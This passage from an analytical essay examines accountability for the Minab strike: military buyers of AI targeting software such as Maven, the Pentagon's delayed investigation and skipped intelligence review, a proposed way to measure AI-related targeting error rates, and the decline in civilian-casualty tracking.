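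The buyers of military software share responsibility, which both popular diagnoses leave out. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the military deploys targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, and so don't get them. If Lewis is right, the automatic check that Palantir added after Minab had been missing partly because its customer hadn't demanded one.

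### The record of ordinary decisions

The Pentagon's findings might settle some of these questions, but it had not released them by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted a report in April. A US official told CNN that Centcom was still reviewing it because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible missteps.

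By early July, the military had also not ordered the standard wider review, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other sources. They almost always do this after a notable strike. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented and said leaders were afraid of embarrassment. A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The US official disagreed, saying the internal investigation was meant to replace the review. If CNN's sources are right, the motive resembles the one Sagan found in Cold War nuclear forces.

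Even a complete report on Minab would describe only one strike. To judge whether Maven made mistakes more common, the Pentagon would need to know how many of the 1,000 or so targets from the first day had outdated records, how many of those were no longer military, and how many of those errors a staff without Maven would have caught. For the ship, it would need to know how often analysts send out false reports with and without chatbots. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had happened before, but that isn't enough to calculate a rate.

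The Pentagon could still get part of the answer. It has the target list from the day before the war and now has a version of Maven that checks for inconsistencies. It could run this check on the whole list and give a random sample of the same files to analysts working without Maven. Investigators could then compare both sets of results with recent imagery. This would show how many bad records each method catches, but not how tired officers would behave on the eve of a war.

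The Pentagon still counts some of the civilians it kills. It reported 153 for 2025, excluding its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). The Minab strike alone killed about as many people. But the Pentagon has stopped developing a database that would have helped it track such incidents, and Truthout reports that the remaining staff at the civilian protection centre may not investigate Minab. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine makes the decision.
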